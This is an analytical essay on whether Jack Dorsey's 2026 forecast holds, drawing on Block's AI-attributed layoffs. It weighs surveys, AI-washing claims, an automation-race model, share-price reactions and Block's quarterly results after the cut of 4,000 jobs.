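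The wording explains much of Mercer's 99%. A company of 10,000 people that expects to leave five posts unfilled counts as expecting "at least some" reduction, and a chief executive would have to be very confident to rule that out for two years. These reductions became "layoffs" in the headline, although a company can also shrink through attrition. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected to shrink how they would do it, and the firms attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people. A vaguer question can also raise the figure. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) mentions a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in which 10% of executives said AI had decreased their need for workers, at a time when only 1% of New York service firms reported AI layoffs.

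Survey results also depend on who is asked. LHH polled only organizations with at least 500 employees that offer severance and help finding a new job. Companies with these benefits are probably more likely than others to be planning layoffs. ResumeTemplates polled managers who said they knew their employer's staffing plans, but a middle manager may be passing on rumours. Large companies also employ more managers, which gives them extra weight in the poll, so 56% of managers may not mean 56% of companies. Even people at the same kind of company can disagree about its future. Yotzov and colleagues put their questions to about 3,000 American workers, who expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years.

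ResumeTemplates used Pollfish, an online polling service, and online polls that pay participants can also attract impostors. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which impostors made up as much as 80% of the respondents in paid online surveys of specialized groups. For their own survey, the researchers recruited American and British executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. These executives' predictions of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have closely matched what happened, but those predictions were part of ordinary business planning, and the effects of a new technology may be harder to forecast.

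Several of the organizations behind the higher figures have a commercial interest in the subject. Mercer and Deloitte advise companies on reorganizing their workforces, LHH earns money when companies lay people off, and ResumeTemplates serves people looking for work. They have an incentive to ask questions that produce striking figures and to publicize the most alarming answers, though this is no reason to think they invented their results.

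Few of the managers in the ResumeTemplates poll expected cuts like Block's. Of the 56% who expected layoffs, 41% gave AI or automation as a reason, which is about 23% of everyone polled. Slightly more, 43%, cited weaker sales or a downturn, and managers could choose several reasons. Only 11% of those expecting layoffs, or about 6% of everyone polled, thought their company would cut more than a quarter of its staff. If AI was as common a reason for these deep cuts as for the others, between 2% and 3% of everyone polled expected a large cut connected with AI. Some of those cuts would come after Dorsey's deadline, since the poll covered the period to the end of June.

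Deloitte's result is harder to discount because the poll covers large businesses, and finance chiefs help decide how many people a company employs. Yotzov and colleagues also found that larger British firms expected AI to have a more negative effect on jobs. If the 52% are right about their own companies, just over half of large British businesses will have cut at least some jobs because of AI by late 2027. This supports the idea that companies are moving in the direction Dorsey predicted. But the figure does not distinguish a cut of 1% from one of 40%, and it covers a period that ends about eight months after Dorsey's deadline.

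### How common layoffs are in an ordinary year

Large companies lay people off every year, so a poll in which most of them expect to do so may reflect normal business. Official American figures give only a rough idea of how common layoffs are among companies, because they count people rather than firms. Layoffs and dismissals usually affect a little over 1% of jobs a month, which adds up to about 13% a year.

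If these job losses were spread at random, about 75% of firms with ten employees would lose at least one person this way in a year (1 − 0.87¹⁰), as would more than 99% of firms with 50. But dismissals are concentrated in certain firms and industries, such as construction and seasonal work, so the true shares are lower, perhaps much lower for small firms. Among companies with thousands of employees, however, the share in an ordinary year must be close to 100% if dismissals for poor performance count. Planned rounds of layoffs are rarer. LHH's 69% would be informative only if compared with answers to the same question in earlier years.

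It is much less common for most firms to shrink over a short period. The New York Fed (2020) found that half of the businesses in its surveys had lower employment in early April 2020, when the pandemic had at least partly shut about 60% of service firms. That shock happened over a few weeks, so it is only a rough guide to how unusual it would be for most companies to shrink within a year.

### Jobs that companies never fill

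Executives may also underestimate what AI has already done, because they can remember dismissing someone more easily than they can notice a job they would otherwise have created. Danish payroll records let researchers look for jobs that were never created without asking executives. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend, then compared the shortfalls with those at firms that had not adopted AI.

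After two years, employment at the adopters had fallen 6% further below its earlier path than employment at the other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. In occupations more exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The head of one of these firms could truthfully say that AI had not led to any layoffs, and might well tell a survey that it had made no difference to employment.

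So the share of firms that AI has affected is probably larger than the 2% to 10% in the surveys of past effects. But this adds little support for Dorsey's forecast. The Danish firms may have just grown more slowly rather than cut jobs, and the gap took more than two years to reach about half of the one-fifth threshold. The gap also came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees, which have few layers of management to remove.

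## Why companies cut jobs and named AI as the reason

Dorsey predicted that other companies would reach the "same conclusion" as Block, so the reasons for their job cuts matter as well as the cuts. A company that dismisses a third of its staff supports his argument if it did so because its managers found that a smaller team with AI can do the work, but not if it did so to pay for data centres, even if the press release mentions AI.

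Executives usually have several motives, and outsiders can't observe them directly. But outsiders can check what evidence a company could show before it cut jobs, how investors reacted, and whether the company gave a government office the same reason it gave the public.

### Whether AI was doing the work

Most companies that cited AI for job cuts probably didn't have a replacement ready. Forrester, a firm that advises companies on technology, estimates that nine out of ten times a chief executive cites AI when announcing job cuts, the company has no mature, tested AI application that could fill the roles, according to longform.social's *Jack Dorsey shrinks Block to ‘intelligence‑native’ model, cutting 4,000 jobs* (2026). Forrester had made the estimate by late February, so it doesn't cover the software companies that cut jobs in the spring, and "nine out of ten" sounds more like a rule of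 thumb than a count. Still, Forrester forecast in January that AI and automation would eliminate 10.4 million American jobs, 6.1% of the total, by 2030.

An executive who names AI as the reason for job cuts may be sincere even without a finished system. Dorsey told shareholders that the tools were improving every week, and an executive who believes that might cut staff now and expect the software to take over their work later. Such a company has reached Dorsey's conclusion, but it is acting on a forecast, and the cuts are not evidence that the forecast is right.

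In early May, Axios found that none of Block, Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify appeared to have given concrete figures for AI productivity on an earnings call before announcing its cuts or restructuring. Block gave its figure for code per engineer on the same day as the layoffs. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios that productivity figures are one way to separate real AI job losses from storytelling by executives. He found claims of AI job losses most believable at large technology companies, which already use AI heavily and have more jobs that it could automate.

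In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes businesses, cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. This is strong evidence that most companies were not about to discover what Block says it discovered. It is weaker evidence against any particular company's claim that AI was the reason for its cuts, because so few firms reported AI layoffs that all of them could belong to the other 10%.

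A better test is whether a company later hires people back, which it shouldn't need to do if AI has really taken over the work. In some studies, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). That is a high failure rate, but about two-thirds had done neither as of June. Some of those companies may not have had time to find out whether the change worked.

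The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* cites data showing that companies that adopted AI intensively increased their workforce by 10%, and treats this as proof that executives are wrong to blame AI for layoffs. The data don't prove that, because growing companies have more money to spend on AI and would probably have hired more people anyway. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use of AI generally shrinks a company's workforce.

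Layoffs may even make AI tools less useful. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs make the remaining staff fear for their jobs and resist the tools meant to make them more efficient. Poor performance could also cause the negative comments, since people at a struggling company may be gloomy about everything, including its AI. If Ma is right, though, a company that cuts jobs before its tools are ready makes it harder for a smaller team to "do more and do it better".

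### Competition and the automation race

Anton Korinek argued that competition may push other companies to follow the first few. This could happen even if some executives haven't been convinced by experience at their own companies. He told Angelo that the effects of AI on jobs were still ambiguous in 2025, but that the technology had advanced rapidly in the months before Block's cut. A company that really can do the same work with fewer people can charge less or spend more on its products. Its rivals then lose customers or profits until they cut too. Dorsey described the same pressure when he said he would rather act on Block's own terms than be forced into it.

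The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) made a blunter version of the argument the day after the announcement. He calculated that Block's revenue per employee would jump 67%, from $2.4 million to $4 million, and thought competitors could not safely ignore such efficiency. But the 67% comes from dividing the same revenue by 6,000 people instead of 10,000, and any company that cut the same share of its staff would show the same gain on the day of the layoff. Rivals have reason to worry only if Block's revenue holds up a year or two later.

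Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, built a mathematical model of an automation race in which every company acts rationally and all of them can end up worse off. The model has an industry of N identical firms. AI can do any job in it for less than a worker's wage, but each additional job is harder to hand over than the last. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's own products, while the owners spend nothing on them. Workers who lose their jobs recover only some of their lost income, through new work or government support. The argument then runs as follows:

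1. A firm that replaces one worker saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI.
2. The worker has less to spend, so the industry as a whole loses sales worth ℓ.
3. The firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that made the cut loses only ℓ/N. Its rivals bear the rest.
4. The firm goes on replacing workers until the difficulty of automating the next job cancels out the benefit to itself, s − ℓ/N. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, where k measures how quickly the difficulty rises.
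5. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier, at (s − ℓ)/k.
6. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess automation. It grows with the number of competitors, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the damage it does.

The table shows an example with values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for illustration. In it, AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, laid-off workers recover 30% of what they lost, and k equals one wage. The saving per job is then 70% of a wage, and the loss of sales is 35% of a wage.

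| Number of firms | Jobs each firm automates | Extra profit per original job, as a share of a wage | Workers' total income, compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% | 55% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, so it stops automating at the most profitable point. Seven competing firms automate almost twice as many jobs and keep only about a quarter of the extra profit. With a very large number of firms, the extra profit disappears and workers lose about half their income.

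Firms foresee these effects but automate anyway, because automating up to the point in step 4 is the best choice for each firm whatever its rivals do. A promise to hold back therefore isn't credible. In the extreme case, automation has no integration costs and replacing a worker reduces the industry's sales by more than the firm saves. Every firm then replaces its entire workforce, though all would have earned more if none had done so. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It requires AI to be fairly expensive or workers to spend a lot in their own industry, and it doesn't arise with the values in the table, where the saving is twice the loss of sales.

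Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also tested possible remedies. A universal basic income would support workers, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change each firm's incentive to automate. Retraining would narrow the gap by helping people find new work at good pay. Only a tax on each automated job equal to the loss the firm imposes on its rivals would close it. In the seven-firm example, that tax would be 30% of a wage.

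More capable AI makes the race to automate worse. If AI also produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates faster than its rivals can take customers from them. When all the firms do this, their gains cancel out, but each has automated more than before.

The model shows that companies could follow Block even if they foresaw the harm, but it is weak evidence that they will do so within a year. It assumes that AI can do the jobs, which is the point in dispute. The firms in it all choose at once, so it can't be used to predict how long the change would take. In the basic version, each firm cuts jobs because AI is cheaper, whatever its rivals do, so Block's example would make no difference. The version in which firms win customers from each other is closer to Korinek's argument.

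In the basic model, a firm also can't use AI to produce more with the same staff. Mike Cannon-Brookes of Atlassian expected software companies to do that, because they always have more they could build. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block's cut and Dorsey's forecast as signs that the race has begun, so using their paper to support the forecast would be circular.

If competition were already driving the cuts, Block's closest rivals should have been among the first to respond. PayPal's plan became public about ten weeks after Dorsey's letter, but PayPal had a new chief executive and falling profits, which are enough to explain it. WiseTech Global, an Australian logistics-software company, cut around 2,000 jobs earlier in the week of Block's cuts, and the data-analysis company C3 AI cut 26% of its workforce on the same day as Block. Both cited AI, but they acted too early to be responding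 to Block. Their cuts are better evidence that several companies reached a similar conclusion independently than that one forced the others to act.

Competition also leads to job cuts more slowly in strictly regulated industries. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in February that the structural change was real but "the one-year synchronised wave is not". He expected regulation, labour law and old computer systems to slow cuts at banks, hospitals and public infrastructure. Even if a rival halves its compliance department, a bank still has to satisfy its own regulator.

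### How investors reacted

Block's shares rose nearly 18% on 27 February, the day after the announcement. Tunguz gives 24% and *The AI productivity promise is cutting your jobs. What can be done?* (Savine, 2026) gives 20%, perhaps because they measured at different times. Block expected the restructuring to cost $450 million to $500 million. If it had roughly 600 million shares worth about $55 each before the announcement, an 18% rise added about $6 billion to its value, some twelve times the upper estimate of that cost.

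Investors had good reason to pay more for Block's shares whether AI was doing the work or the company had simply employed too many people, as long as the business held up. If the 4,000 lost jobs had cost an average of $200,000 a year, Block would save $800 million annually and recover the charge in seven or eight months. Block also reported strong growth and raised its profit forecast on the same day, so the layoffs may not account for the whole rise in the share price.

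By 27 March, Block's shares had lost most of that gain, closing at $55.98, according to Savine. But in early May, Axios found that they were ahead of the S&P 500 for the year, while shares of Coinbase, Pinterest and Shopify, which had also linked restructuring to AI, were behind. Coinbase had only just announced its layoffs, so its shares' earlier poor performance can't have been a reaction to them.

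Executives who hoped to repeat Block's success had little reason for confidence. Goldman Sachs analysts had already examined how share prices responded to layoffs in 2025 (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). They found that most of the recent increase in layoffs came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as automation and new technology. Investors had often welcomed strategic restructuring in the past, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. The analysts thought investors didn't believe the explanations. The companies' capital spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster than those of others in their industries, and their profits had grown more slowly.

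Ma's study covers a longer period, with hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American listed companies over five years. It uses an event study to measure how share prices moved around announcements. The average return after an AI layoff was close to zero, and more than half of the announcements drew a negative or negligible reaction. Ma names Block as one of the exceptions.

CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, down about 25% on average, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). That average doesn't show that investors punished the group as a whole, because it excludes the ten companies whose shares hadn't fallen. If those ten had gained about 32.5% on average, the average change for all 23 would be zero.

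The count also mixes periods of very different lengths. Salesforce fell 32% over more than eight months and Nike fell 35% over about four, long enough for tariffs, the war in Iran and ordinary business problems to affect their share prices. Market Briefs also cites a 54% fall at Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers that isn't in the S&P 500. The two studies of reactions to announcements are better evidence of what investors thought of the layoffs themselves.

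The share price could still have been a motive, because executives act on what they expect. A chief executive who had watched Block gain 18% in a day might well have hoped for the same. Naming AI could also limit a fall in the share price. Shares that fell by 2% after a company cited automation might have fallen further if it had admitted to weak sales. But a company that cuts jobs mainly to please investors hasn't necessarily learned anything about how many people it needs. Share price gains have also been too unreliable to push most companies into cutting a fifth or more of their staff.

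Daniel Keum, who teaches management at Columbia Business School, argues that if every company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, none of them gains an advantage. Block's shareholders could profit from a job cut that its rivals hadn't made. If Dorsey's forecast came true, that advantage would shrink, and companies that cut jobs later could expect a smaller reward.

### Saving on payroll to pay for AI

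Some companies cut staff because AI is expensive. Atlassian, Oracle and Meta all linked their layoffs to AI spending, and Ma found that when listed companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced more AI job cuts. He thinks managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return, and that cutting payroll is the quickest way to do it. Some of the companies he studied laid people off to free money for AI they had not yet bought.

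Rogelberg reported in October that companies would spend more than $730 billion on AI in 2026, and that Ahuja, Block's finance chief, expected that many of the workforce changes needed to justify that spending would displace workers. But layoffs can cover only a small part of it. If each of the 142,393 jobs that Challenger counted as AI-attributed by November had cost $150,000 a year, eliminating them would save about $21 billion a year, or about 3% of the 2026 spending.

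Payroll savings cover more of the AI bill at a company that only uses AI tools. Shelagh Glaser, the finance chief of the chip-design software company Synopsys, said at the same event as Ahuja that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't". If a company with 1,000 engineers spent $20,000 a year on AI for each of them, it could pay the whole bill by cutting 100 jobs that cost $200,000 each. A software company could therefore cut a tenth of its staff to pay for AI tools that had not replaced anyone.

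The need to pay for AI can explain layoffs at companies that build data centres or give every programmer expensive agents, though it would be much harder to explain a 40% cut this way. Most companies mainly pay for subscriptions and don't have such large bills, so this need gives a restaurant group or a manufacturer little reason to follow Block.

Cutting staff to pay for AI doesn't improve returns on it either, according to research by the consultancy Gartner cited in TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). This fits Ma's view that the cuts hold back the people meant to use the tools.

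### The case for AI washing

Three days after Block announced its job cuts, Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about companies that present ordinary cost-cutting as progress. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also warned that some companies are "AI-washing" layoffs they might have made anyway. Altman has a commercial interest in keeping OpenAI from being blamed for unemployment, but he also sells AI to companies and has no obvious reason to play down how much work it can do.

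In a January report, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics had argued that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, according to *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The firm based this partly on Challenger's figures for the first eleven months of 2025, in which employers attributed only 4.5% of job cuts to AI and more than four times as many to market and economic conditions. It suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Fortune, 2026).

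Oxford Economics only suspected that some firms were doing this, but Angelo, writing about Block the following month, described the report as having found that many supposed AI layoffs really resulted from overhiring. The 4.5% figure doesn't establish that either. It shows that few employers cited AI, which is good evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but it doesn't show whether those employers were telling the truth. If AI were such an attractive excuse, we might expect more companies to have used it.

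The share of announced job cuts that companies attributed to AI rose to 21% in 2026. This may be because executives found a better excuse, or because the tools improved as much as Dorsey and Korinek thought they would.

Official layoff notices are a more direct test. American employers must warn the authorities before large layoffs, and since March 2025 New York's form for these notices has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Companies that tick it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. If they had cited technology at Challenger's 2025 rate of 4.5%, about seven would have ticked the box. This comparison is loose because Challenger's figure is a percentage of jobs, and a few large employers account for many of them.

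No company ticked the box, but companies have reasons to leave it empty even when AI played a part. A tick may attract attention from politicians, unions and lawyers, and an executive who believes in AI may not be able to name one product that replaced 50 people. The notices also cover only one state, and most predate the spring surge in cuts attributed to AI. Still, they show that companies are much more willing to credit AI in front of investors than on a government form, so at least some of the public claims must be imprecise or some of the forms incomplete.

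Amazon's explanation for its October 2025 layoffs changed within weeks, according to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software company. An internal memo from Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, linked the layoffs to AI. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, then said they were "not really AI-driven, not right now" and attributed them to culture.

Blaming AI for job cuts can also give an employer power over the remaining workers. Mo Bitar, a software developer and company founder, argues that frightened workers are less likely to ask for a raise or change jobs, which leaves more money for AI. Briggs told Axios that this made sense in the short term, although higher productivity has tended to raise wages over time.

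But AI is a risky excuse for job cuts, as the backlash at Standard Chartered and the employee revolt at Meta showed. Atlassian and monday.com took care to deny that they were simply replacing people with AI, which suggests that not all executives saw naming AI as an easy way to turn bad news into good.

### When overhiring and AI are both causes

A company can cut jobs both because it overhired and because AI reduces the number of people it needs, though critics often treat overhiring as the real reason and AI as the false one. Dorsey acknowledged that Block had hired too many people. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees but needs only 8,000 with its old tools and 6,000 with AI. If it cuts 4,000 jobs, overhiring accounts for half of the cuts and AI for the other half. An executive who mentions only AI and a critic who mentions only overhiring are both giving incomplete explanations.

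The two causes can also reinforce each other. Managers may tolerate spare staff for years because finding out who is needed is slow and unpleasant, but a new technology forces them to do it. Block's managers asked whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting now, and answering honestly would have exposed jobs that were unnecessary even without AI.

How much AI and overhiring each contributed matters for the forecast, because other companies can copy only the cuts that AI made possible. In the example, a company that had never overhired would start with 8,000 people and cut 2,000, or 25%. That would pass the one-fifth threshold only because the example assumes large savings from AI. If AI had accounted for 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs, the company would go from 7,000 people to 6,000, a cut of 14%, which is below the threshold. The pandemic hiring boom was strongest in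 technology, so most other companies have fewer unnecessary jobs to cut.

Economists disagree about how much overhiring was left by 2026. J.P. Gownder of Forrester, quoted by SoftwareSeni, attributes the layoffs to pandemic conditions that no longer hold. Briggs says the larger technology companies had already fully corrected for the boom and returned to their long-run employment trends. If he is right, overhiring is a poor explanation for their more recent cuts, and AI or its cost becomes more likely. But individual companies can still have too many people even if the industry as a whole is back on trend.

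### Which motives would prove Dorsey right

Dorsey would be right for the reason he gave if most companies restructured because they had found that smaller teams could do more with AI. Companies that cut jobs because they expected AI tools to improve would also count, since they would have accepted his argument, though they might later regret the cuts.

Job cuts driven by competition would also prove Dorsey right if the first companies to cut really became more efficient, because their rivals would be responding to the advantage he described. But if those companies only looked more efficient because they had divided the same revenue by fewer people, their rivals would be copying a mistake.

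If most companies cut jobs to raise their share prices, pay for AI or correct old hiring mistakes, Dorsey's forecast would look accurate for the wrong reason. But their later hiring would differ from that of companies that had reached his conclusion. Companies that had only needed money could start hiring again when their finances improved, and those that had cut too deeply would need to rehire. Companies that agreed with Dorsey would stay small even as their sales grew.

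The best evidence for Dorsey's explanation comes from technology companies, where AI tools work well and people use them heavily. There is little sign that executives elsewhere were coming to accept it. In a survey of 1,200 chief executives that the consultancy EY-Parthenon published in May, 20% expected AI to reduce hiring, down from 46% in 2024, according to Axios.

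## What happened at Block after the cuts

Block's results are evidence of whether Dorsey's conclusion was right, because other companies would have little reason to copy its restructuring if it failed. In the first three quarters of 2026, Block's gross profit grew quickly and its adjusted profit grew even faster. Block started laying people off again the day after it reported its third-quarter results.

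### Whether Block had too many people

Block had 3,835 employees at the end of 2019, when it was still called Square, and about 13,000 by late 2023, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Its purchase of the pay-later lender Afterpay during that period probably accounts for some of the increase. Dorsey thought the hiring had gone too far, and wrote in a note to staff at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024).

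Dorsey limited Block's headcount to about 12,000 and laid off nearly 1,000 people in early 2024. In March 2025 he cut 931 more and closed 748 vacancies, according to Engadget's *Block reportedly lays off almost 1,000 employees*. Payments Dive breaks the 931 down into 460 people dismissed for performance, 391 for "strategy" and 80 managers. Dorsey told staff he was making the 2025 cuts all at once because Block was behind. He also wrote that he was not "replacing folks with AI", according to PYMNTS's *Block Cuts 8% of Staff Citing ‘Strategy’ and ‘Performance’ Issues*.

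By February 2026 Block had shrunk by more than a fifth from its peak. Estrada (2026) reports that when critics blamed the new cut on overhiring, Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic but said it had corrected its structure in 2024.

Block had been developing goose, its software for running AI agents, since early 2024, so Dorsey could have blamed AI in March 2025. He chose not to, which makes his later explanation easier to believe. It also gives him some support that Block was well below his limit of 12,000 employees when he made the big cut.

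Dorsey's limit on headcount was the most people he would allow, which may have been many more than Block needed. He kept cutting after he set it, and up to a tenth of the staff were at risk of losing their jobs in performance reviews just before the February announcement. The 2025 layoffs were also meant to flatten the organization, months before the improvement in AI models that he says changed his mind. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (December 2026) reported that he attributed the 4,000 dismissals to a chain of command that slowed information down. Block had been trying to fix that problem before it gave AI as the reason for cuts.

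Fortune (2026) reported that a woman who joined Block to build AI lost her job weeks later. Neither explanation fits her case well, because Block would have had little reason to hire her if it knew it was overstaffed, and would seem to need her if it was reorganizing around AI. Her case fits better with Dorsey's account that the whole decision took less than three weeks.

### Results by quarter

The table compares each quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Adjusted operating income, Block's preferred measure of profit, counts pay in shares as a cost but leaves out restructuring charges and money set aside for legal cases. The figures for the first quarter and for 2025 come from Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its May letter to shareholders. The second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026).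 The third-quarter results and fourth-quarter forecast come from SmartArena's *Block* (2026).

| Quarter | Gross profit, 2025 | Gross profit, 2026 | Growth | Adjusted operating income, 2025 | Adjusted operating income, 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $2.29 billion | $2.91 billion | 27% | $466 million | $728 million | 56% |
| Second | $2.54 billion | $3.17 billion | 25% | $550 million | $864 million | 57% |
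| Third | $2.66 billion | $3.24 billion | 22% | $480 million | $923 million | 92% |
| Fourth (forecast) | $2.87 billion | $3.32 billion | 15% | $588 million | $1,005 million | 71% |

Block raised its forecast for the year with each set of results. In February it expected gross profit of $12.2 billion and profit growth of 54%, which implies adjusted operating income of about $3.2 billion. In November it expected gross profit of $12.63 billion and adjusted operating income of $3.52 billion.

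The 92% rise is partly due to an unusually weak third quarter in 2025, when adjusted operating income was lower than in the quarter before. But Block's unadjusted profit fell to $346 million in the first nine months of 2026, from $1.19 billion a year earlier. It lost $309 million in the first quarter, then earned $89 million in the second and $566 million in the third.

Much of that fall had nothing to do with the layoffs. Block recorded $495 million in restructuring charges through September, according to Baller Alert, which is within the range it gave in February. It also set aside large sums for legal cases. Changes in the value of its bitcoin holdings also affected the totals, including a $230 million gain in the third quarter. The adjusted figures are a better guide to how the business was running, though shareholders still bear the legal costs.

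### How much came from lending

Cash App's gross profit rose 27% in the third quarter, while its monthly users rose only 4%. It earned more from each user, largely through lending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion and that lending drove the rise in adjusted operating income "almost entirely".

That seems too strong, because Block counts loans that customers fail to repay as an operating expense and doesn't subtract them from gross profit. Losses on transactions, loans and other money owed by consumers rose 65.6% from a year earlier to $601.7 million, an increase of about $240 million, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). The next table uses these figures to break down the $443 million rise in adjusted operating income.

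| Change from the third quarter of 2025 | Approximate effect on adjusted operating income |
| --- | --- |
| Higher gross profit at Cash App | +$450 million |
| Higher gross profit at Square | +$140 million |
| Lower gross profit elsewhere, and rounding | −$10 million |
| Higher losses on loans and transactions | −$240 million |
| Lower costs of all other kinds | +$100 million |
| Total | +$440 million |

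Even if lending produced all of Cash App's extra gross profit, it would have added only about $210 million after losses, just under half of the total. The true share is probably lower, because Cash App also earns more when customers pay with its card. This assumes that all the extra losses were Cash App's, which can't be exactly right, but most of them probably came from its loans.

The layoffs helped profit by reducing the costs in the last row before the total. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, but its costs other than losses fell by only about $100 million. The company was spending some of the savings elsewhere. In the first quarter, for example, its adjusted sales and marketing costs rose 22%, and higher software and cloud computing bills offset part of its savings on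 product developers' pay.

If the business had otherwise done equally well, adjusted operating income in the third quarter would have been roughly $700 million to $720 million without the savings from the February job cuts. It would still have grown by 45% to 50%.

### Why growth after the cut proves little

Block's growth was speeding up long before the February layoffs. Gross profit grew 9% in the first quarter of 2025 and 24% in the fourth, when the company still had over 10,000 people. Growth peaked at 27% in the first quarter of 2026, with the pre-layoff workforce in place for two of the three months, and has slowed since. The slowdown isn't evidence that the layoffs did harm, because each later quarter was compared with a stronger one from the year before, and Block's loans, which had nearly tripled in one year, were unlikely to do so again.

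The best available comparison is with Block's forecast from November 2025, before it planned the cut. Block then expected gross profit of $11.98 billion for 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *Jack Dorsey's Block Cutting 10% of Staff in Third Layoff Since 2024*. Its latest forecast is about 5% higher. Block made $10.36 billion in 2025, so the old forecast already included roughly 70% of the growth it now expects for 2026. AI might explain some of the remaining 30%, but so might a lending boom that was bigger than Block had expected.

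Block expects gross profit to grow 15% in 2027. Its target before the cut was growth in the "mid-teens" every year to 2028. It expects adjusted operating income to grow 30%, so it appears to expect much higher profits from about the same rate of growth. That would be a success for shareholders, and it fits the idea that fewer people can do the same work, though Dorsey had claimed that they could do more.

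Gross profit per employee can overstate Block's improvement after the cuts. Block told investors in March that the figure had doubled since 2019, according to Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Investor update summary* (2026). It was about $1 million in 2025 and would be about $2.1 million in 2026 with 6,000 employees, or $1.26 million with 10,000. As with revenue per employee, most of the rise comes from having fewer employees.

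Block dismissed about 40% of its staff without visible damage to its sales in the next two full quarters. Damage could take longer to appear, since customers are still using products that a larger team built, and Block's loans depend on credit software it developed over several years. Gross profit would have held up whether AI had taken over the work of the 4,000 people or much of their work hadn't mattered to customers, so the results don't show whether Dorsey's explanation or the critics' is right.

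### Code, incidents and new products

Dorsey's claim is about how much work a team can do. Block said in its May letter that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many code changes by mid-April as in January. Builderbot, an internal AI tool, was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with a person approving them at the end.

The increase is far larger than the 40% Block cited in February. Some of it may reflect who left, because keeping the most productive engineers raises the average even if their tools don't change. It also seems to have levelled off. VectorShift's summary of the August results gives a rise of 150% since the start of the year, the same 2.5 times that Block had reached in April. Dorsey had told shareholders that the tools were getting better faster every week, so a further rise over the summer would have been good evidence for him.

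Block reported that incidents per code change fell by over 70% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and by over 40% from the fourth quarter of 2025. Together, these figures imply that the rate had already fallen by about half by the end of 2025, before the cuts. Block said the rate kept improving in the two months after the cuts, and credited both AI and a wider effort to make its systems reliable.

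The number of incidents can rise even if the rate per change falls. Suppose Block now has 40% fewer engineers, each making 2.5 times as many changes. Total changes would be 50% higher (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5), so the rate would have to fall by a third to keep the number of incidents the same.

Square shipped 130 features in the first half of the year, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to VectorShift. At Meta, a jump in code similar to Block's had produced only 36% more features, so Block seems to have been much better at turning code into products. But features vary widely in size, companies count them differently, and two of those six months came before most of the layoffs took effect.

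Block also launched some larger products, including Cash App Mobile (a $40-a-month phone plan) and Buzz (software in which people and AI agents work together). When asked about the reorganization on Block's August earnings call, Dorsey said it was "definitely on track" (Block, 2026). He called the speed of product releases the biggest proof and pointed to the very small team behind Buzz. A small team that builds one new product quickly is good evidence about new products but weaker evidence about the routine work of running a payments company, such as answering customers, investigating fraud and satisfying regulators.

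Block expected its first revenue from selling AI tools in the fourth quarter, so none of its growth through September came directly from them. Square's gross profit growth rose from 7% in late 2025 to 14% in the third quarter, and faster product releases may have helped. But in its May letter, Block attributed Square's first-quarter gross profit growth mainly to financial products, especially loans to sellers. It also credited its field sales team, which signs up shops and restaurants in person, with bringing in new payment volume. Block expanded that team in the first quarter, when it also dismissed 4,000 other employees.

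### Whether other companies could copy Block

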